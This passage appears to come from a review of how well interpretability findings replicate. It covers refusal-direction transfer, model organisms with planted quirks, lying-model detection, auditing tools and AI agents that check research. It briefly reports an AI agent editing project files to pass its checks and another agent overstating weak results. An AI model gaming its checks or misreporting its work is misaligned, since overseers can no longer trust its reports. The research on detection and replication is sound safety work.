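where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A direction along which the prompts vary a great deal passes through almost intact, and one along which they never vary comes out as zero. Mathematics problems presumably differ very little in harmfulness, so a map fitted only to them loses the refusal direction. The team combined these factors into a coverage score between 0 and 1. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%.

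This helps explain why three of the same researchers had earlier found that a map fitted in one subject area did badly in another. In the new study, such maps again predicted activations in other areas worse than a constant would, but one map fitted to all nine areas did almost as well as the specialised ones. Syed reported in 2026 that a transferred direction for misaligned behaviour changed models about as much as random directions did. Armstrong and colleagues did not re-test that direction, so this failure remains unresolved.

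The 102% for refusal is less surprising than it looks, because a map fitted to harmful and harmless requests can capture where the second model puts each kind, even without labels. If the first model separates the two kinds, the map will tend to turn the first model's refusal direction into something close to the second model's own. Rebuilding the direction in the second model from the same 32 prompts worked about as well, at 97%. The 54% from a map fitted to ordinary questions is therefore better evidence that the two models already had something in common. The result for correct answers on ARC is more useful in practice, because that direction could not be found from the second model's unlabelled activations, and the carried version worked about as well as one built from about 25 labelled questions.

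Recovery also leaves out models in which the tool didn't work originally. In two of the 11 models, the direction for correct answers didn't beat the model's own choices on ARC by at least five percentage points, so the team excluded both models as targets.

Trott argues that researchers who generalise from a few models need to state which population the models represent, and that nobody yet knows what a representative sample would look like. The 11 models here are all open transformers trained for chat, so the 110 pairs amount to far fewer than 110 independent tests. The team allowed for this by resampling models instead of pairs, which made their margins of error two to three times wider. Transfer through a map also shows only one of the kinds of sameness that Trott distinguishes. The transferred direction has the same function in both models, but it may arise at a different point in training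 or depend on different components.

### How the training of a test model affects the result

Model organisms give researchers a ground truth, but they are realistic tests only if planted behaviours look like natural ones inside the model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same quirks in several ways and compared how easily tools found them.

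They used two models with about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Some versions learned the quirk from sample conversations, some from documents that took it for granted, and some from pairs of better and worse answers. They trained most versions both with and without unrelated data. For the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into the original data for one stage of the model's training. They adjusted the training so that the versions with a given quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

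Large differences remained, most clearly with distillation, in which a new model learns only from the answers of one that already has the quirk. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. The realistic version was usually among the hardest to interpret, both for the oracle and for a steering-based method. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual model organisms are easy to interpret partly because their training text has an unnatural style, which a distilled model doesn't pick up.

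This doesn't suggest a simple correction, because the ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Earlier work had found that adding unrelated data makes quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using the oracle, adding such data made quirks harder to find twice, made them easier to find twice, and changed little in the other four. Chance in training seems an unlikely explanation, since changing the order of the data had little effect. However, the team checked this only for the cake quirk, which the tools rarely found anyway. The models were also very small, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

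Cooney and colleagues trained all 13 of their lying models with the same recipe, on edited conversations. The recipe mattered a lot for quirks, so a different one could well have changed their figures for trained lies. They acknowledge that lying that arises in other ways may be easier or harder to detect.

### Reading the transcript instead

Another way to avoid the problem is to test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, searched real user conversations for surprising responses and edited the prompts to find out what had caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a short program containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. It gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the two inputs to `a` and `b`, it gave the wrong range in only one of 30, so the original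 names had caused most of the errors.

Each experiment became a yes-or-no question about whether an edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. The correct answer was yes if the rate had changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had changed by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions, either from the transcript alone or with up to five uses of a tool that reads activations. The tools were an activation oracle, an SAE with labelled features, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences.

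None of the tools improved on reading the transcript. This held for both models studied, with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of Claude, and after an automated overnight search for better prompts and settings. The tools changed some answers, but their output was misleading to Claude or lacked the relevant information often enough to cancel out the benefit.

All three kinds of tool had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier studies. Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from where the cause is. A planted secret shows up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural response is usually in the prompt, where the reader of the transcript can already see it. The reader still needs the link between the cause and the response, which the tools rarely supplied. For edits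 that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

The test favours the transcript in one respect, because every behaviour tested has a cause that someone can find by editing the prompt. Interpretability tools might do better where no such edit exists, for example when a model suspects it is being tested but never writes this down. The researchers also barred tools that change activations, because using one would come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. The comparison therefore excluded steering vectors. It also did not include probes trained for a particular property.

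## When a changed result shows that a claim was overstated

Contrast-consistent search kept its accuracy when a Google team re-tested it, but the team's experiments undermined the claim that it finds truth. Researchers can therefore claim too much even when their numbers hold up. A lower number in a re-test also doesn't always contradict what they claimed.

### What counts as overstatement

Researchers overstate a finding when their claim is stronger or wider than the evidence they had. A claim is too strong if, for example, it asserts a cause when the evidence shows only a correlation. It is too wide if it covers models, data or behaviours that the researchers neither tested nor had good reason to think were similar to those they tested.

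The cases below start from the same invented experiment. A team trains a probe for sarcasm on one language model and measures 90% accuracy on forum posts.

| What the team wrote | What happened later | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| "The probe is 90% accurate on forum posts in this model" | It is 65% accurate on news comments | Narrow but true |
| "Our probe detects sarcasm in language models" | It is 65% accurate on news comments | Overstatement |
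| "Our probe detects sarcasm in language models" | It is 90% accurate on many kinds of text in ten more models | Overstatement that turned out to be right |
| "The probe is 90% accurate on forum posts in this model" | The team finds test posts in its training data, and the true figure is 70% | Error |
| "The probe is 90% accurate on forum posts in this model" | A news site reports that AI can now detect sarcasm | Exaggeration by a reader |

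The third diagnosis is fair, though it may seem harsh. The team had tested only one model and one kind of text when it made the claim, so anyone who relied on it unknowingly took a risk. In the fourth case the team was wrong, but its claim went no further than the evidence it thought it had.

Real papers are often harder to classify. An abstract that refers to "language models" is an overstatement if the study tested only one, even if the limitations section mentions this, because many people read only the abstract. How broad a claim should be is also a matter of degree, since a claim that covered only the tested inputs would be useless. The refusal study used 11 chat models from five families, which gives more reason to expect the same result in a twelfth than testing a single model would.

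### From "the number fell" to "the claim was overstated"

Four premises have to hold before a lower number contradicts a claim:

1. The original claim covered the new setting.
2. The new test measures the same quantity as the old one.
3. The second team followed the procedure, including any tuning it requires.
4. The difference is larger than chance would produce.

A changed result does not show that a claim was overstated if the researchers had already limited the claim to exclude the new conditions. OpenAI warned that even its best neuron descriptions might do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so a low score on such text would not contradict its claim. Many papers state no limits, so the reader has to supply them. If "our method finds circuits" is read as a claim about every network, almost any paper overstates its results, but almost none does if the sentence is read as a claim about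 GPT-2 small. A reasonable compromise is to judge the sentence by what an ordinary user of the method would expect after reading it.

The second premise fails when a new metric or ablation changes the question. This happened with the human-made circuit for indirect objects, so its very different scores can all be right. The third premise failed for Qwen2.5 72B until the researchers applied the refusal vector at a different depth. The procedure can also be unclear, as in the paper on the Apollo deception probe, which describes a different threshold from the one in its code. This is an error in the description and does not by itself show that anyone overstated the result.

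Judging the fourth premise takes some arithmetic. Suppose a probe classifies 80 of 100 examples correctly in the original study and 72 of 100 in a replication, and a keyword search is known to get 70% right. The first result is 2.5 standard errors above the keyword search and the second only 0.4, so someone who checks each for statistical significance will record a success and then a failure. But the two results differ from each other by only 1.3 standard errors. A prediction interval makes the right comparison. It gives the range in which a new result should fall 95% of the time if nothing has changed:

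$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)}=0.80\pm0.11.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the original accuracy, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two sample sizes. The replication's 72% lies inside the range of 69% to 91%. For noisier measures, such as some SAE scores, the gap between the original and the replication has to be much larger to be evidence of a real difference.

Replicators in other fields often skip this step. *The Replication Assessment Problem in Software Engineering* (2026) examined ten replication studies and found that only six clearly stated the basis for their verdict. None used prediction intervals or compared confidence intervals.

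Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the claim was false in the new setting. Suppose a team tests 30 varied chat models, finds an effect in every one, and writes that the effect is common in chat models. If next year's models work differently, the team made a reasonable prediction that failed. To call the claim an overstatement, a critic has to show that the original evidence was too weak to support it.

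### Comparing a claim's wording with its method

A critic can also compare a claim with its evidence without repeating any measurements. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) do this in *Position* with the causal ladder, Judea Pearl's ranking of questions. Each rung needs stronger evidence than the one below. The table applies the ladder to a model that refuses some requests.

| Rung | Question | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
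|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusals? | A probe can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the safeguards, what change would have made the model refuse? | That change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work for other prompts |

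Counterfactual claims are hard to support because they require assumptions about what would have stayed the same. Swapping an activation and observing the result is an intervention, even when researchers describe it in counterfactual terms. Even the kind of evidence a claim requires can fit several explanations. More than one circuit can pass the same test, so a successful intervention doesn't show that researchers have found *the* mechanism.

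In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and assigned a rung to each claim's method and a rung to its wording. A probing paper that states "the model encodes sentiment", for instance, has a method on the first rung and wording on the third. Of the 185 claims they could score, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 63%) had wording on a higher rung than the method. The gap was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. The rate averaged 64% in papers on circuit discovery and 35% in applied papers. It was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a shortage of space does not explain the overstatement.

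For 12 of the 99 claims, the gap came only from conventional wording, such as calling the circuit the researchers had found "the circuit". Under a stricter rule that excludes these claims, the share falls to 47%.

The figure depends heavily on which coder is used. Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main results with some human oversight. When seven language models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims from fixed instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large, with 42% for Claude Opus 4.5. That range is wider than the published confidence interval, which reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of papers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement about which rung a claim's wording belongs on was 0.56, just below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

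Whether a claim counts as overstated can also depend on how a single word is interpreted. The coders' instructions put "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but a checklist at the end of the same paper puts "X encodes Y" on the lowest rung. By the checklist, the probing paper above would have no gap.

The coders also treated "may encode" as "encodes" and ignored limits stated elsewhere in a paper. The study therefore measures what a hurried reader might conclude, which mixes overstatement by researchers with exaggeration by readers. It also doesn't measure how broadly a claim generalizes, so a paper that tested one model and claimed that a probe could read sentiment from every language model would have a gap of zero.

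Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the 53.5% as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. One of their examples is a paper that claimed much more than its method could support, yet several groups have replicated its findings. Joshi and colleagues coded whether each finding had replicated, but they report no replication rate, and their analysis script has the comparison between wording and replication turned off. The study therefore can't show whether strongly worded claims fail to replicate more often than cautious ones.

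### Using AI agents to check the research

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI agent that reads an interpretability project, runs its code and fills in a checklist. The checklist covers coherence (whether the conclusions match the results), reproducibility, and whether the findings extend to at least one new model or example. Of the 30 projects the agent evaluated, over 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check.

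These headline figures are mostly about research by AI agents, which produced 20 of the 30 projects. Ten of those were attempts to replicate known results and ten were answers to open questions. The remaining ten projects were code repositories from human researchers' papers.

| Projects | Share of checks passed |
|---|---|
| Human researchers' repositories | 78.9% |
| Agents' replications of known results | 75.0% |
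| Agents' answers to open questions | 75.7% |

The human and agent projects have similar averages but fail in different ways. One human-written repository was missing the code for two of the reported experiments, and another had a notebook file too damaged to open. These gaps prevent anyone from checking the results, but they don't show that the results are wrong. An agent that looked for the indirect-object circuit clearly overstated its result when it concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, even though its circuit had scored −4.2% of the model's performance. None of the agents' projects passed the check for error bars or significance tests, while six of the ten human ones did.

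A failed check is weak evidence of a serious problem. Bai and colleagues ran MechEvalAgent three times on each project and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. Suppose each check of a sound item wrongly fails 3% of the time, independently of the others. With ten reproducibility items and three runs, a flawless project has a $1-0.97^{30}\approx60\%$ chance of at least one failure. A check can also fail when the original result wasn't inflated. In one agent's project, a correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 when MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset instead of the first 20 examples, and this counted as a failure because the two figures differed by more than 5%.

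Human reviewers using the same checklist found 87 failures across the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one reviewer. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the main claim from each of 16 recently published interpretability papers, without the paper or its code, and had them design and run their own experiments to test it. Human experts graded the work. The system, also called Mechanist, scored between 83% and 92% on its use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis.

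These grades measure the quality of the agents' experiments, and the study doesn't report how many of the 16 claims held up. A careful experiment that contradicted a claim could score as well as one that supported it. A contradiction would also be hard to interpret, because the agents had to invent the procedure. Some of their failures would not count against the original paper. In one steering experiment that required a particular method, the general-purpose agent Claude Code substituted another. A third system, AI Scientist, often ran out of attempts while dealing with missing software or unusual file layouts.

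### Why counts of successes and failures mislead

In *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, Buzbas and Devezer (2026) argue against summarizing many checks by reporting how many findings "replicated". Their title adapts Gelman and Stern's 2006 observation that a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other, as with the 80% and 72% above.

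Their argument starts from the fact that replications are rarely exact. Each way of carrying out an experiment has its own chance of success. Let $\mu$ be the average chance, and let $\rho$ measure how much the chance varies, from 0 (not at all) to 1. If all $m$ replications share one way of doing things, their results are correlated, and they carry only as much information about $\mu$ as

$$m_e=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

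exact replications. With $\rho=0.1$, a hundred replications are worth about nine exact ones, and 274 are worth about ten. It is like taking a hundred readings from a single thermometer that may run hot. With 50 replications and $\rho=0.15$, the observed success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 100% if $\mu$ is 80%, and from 0% to 54% if $\mu$ is 20%. Since these ranges overlap, the count may not separate a finding that usually replicates from one that usually fails.

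That conclusion depends on the replications sharing the same conditions. In most projects each team makes its own choices, so conditions vary, and Buzbas and Devezer accept that a model with varying conditions is closer to real practice. Under that model, a hundred replications do count as a hundred separate results, and the average success rate becomes more precise as they accumulate. But the average doesn't show how much findings differ in their chance of replicating. About half the replications will succeed if every finding has a 50% chance of replicating, or if half the findings always replicate and the other half never do. Their strongest conclusion therefore depends on the less realistic model, but under either model a success rate is a poor guide to any particular finding.

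Their main example shows how much information is lost when a replication is reported only as a success or failure. In Many Labs 4, 17 laboratories repeated a psychology experiment on whether thinking about death makes people favour a pro-American writer. The effect replicated in one of them. The original effect was 1.29 standard deviations, from a comparison of 23 people, while the new effects averaged 0.055 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Calculating from these figures puts the average effect between about −0.07 and 0.18. The effect in these laboratories was therefore far smaller than the original. The count of one in 17 is not enough to show this, because 17 small studies could also miss a moderate effect.

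Buzbas and Devezer value replication for estimating the size of an effect and how much it varies between contexts. But they caution against treating the original study as the standard, because it is as noisy as any other study of its size. Researchers tend to replicate significant results, which overestimate the effect on average, so a replication is likely to find a smaller effect even if the original team did nothing wrong.

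A report on an interpretability replication would be better if it listed the effect in each model on the same scale, with its uncertainty and anything the researchers had to change, instead of saying only "replicated in 10 of 11 models". Readers could then see that the refusal vectors failed only in a model that already seldom refused.

### Reporting practices and their costs

The quickest improvement is to match the wording of a claim to the method. The checklist by Joshi and colleagues asks researchers to write down what they measured, which rung their method and their claim are on, which other explanations remain, what they varied, and where the finding applies. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, they can run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb. Given the confusion over "encodes", it is safer to write that a probe can read the property from a certain layer. A narrower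 claim may look less impressive to reviewers, however, and the pilot study did not test whether the checklist makes papers more accurate.

Releasing code, data and trained weights takes more effort, but it makes results much easier to check. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best AI agent tested reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers that had released all three, 27% of those without weights, and 12% of those without code. The papers may have differed in other ways, so the missing material may not explain the whole gap. Some researchers can't release everything, as with the benchmark that belonged to Boeing.

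Checking a human-written repository took the reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study an average of 3.35 hours, and took the agent about one hour. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a small randomised study in which people reproduced results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Those working with an agent took less than half as long as those working without one. The real difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the work was finished. On a separate benchmark of papers whose code was known to run, the best agents reproduced nearly everything. Running the original code is therefore becoming quick enough to do routinely when the code works.

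Repeated runs and proper baselines take more compute. Doing enough training runs to distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones would take about 144 hours on one GPU for sparse probing and at least 4,800 for causal editing. A team without that much compute can still report the spread over the runs it has and state that the comparison is inconclusive.

Researchers who re-measure someone else's method should first try to reproduce the original number under the original conditions, even though this takes time and the result is already known. Dotsinski and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small and Pythia before moving to Llama, so a fault in their code was unlikely to explain the weaker result on Llama. Changing one thing at a time after that requires more experiments but lets researchers tell which change mattered. It also helps to fix the settings and the smallest meaningful difference in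 advance, as Mahale did for circuits, although a plan made too early may leave out a setting that turns out to be important.

Anyone who concludes that the original researchers overstated their finding should quote the sentence at issue and any limits stated elsewhere in the paper. Readers can then judge whether the claim covered the new setting.
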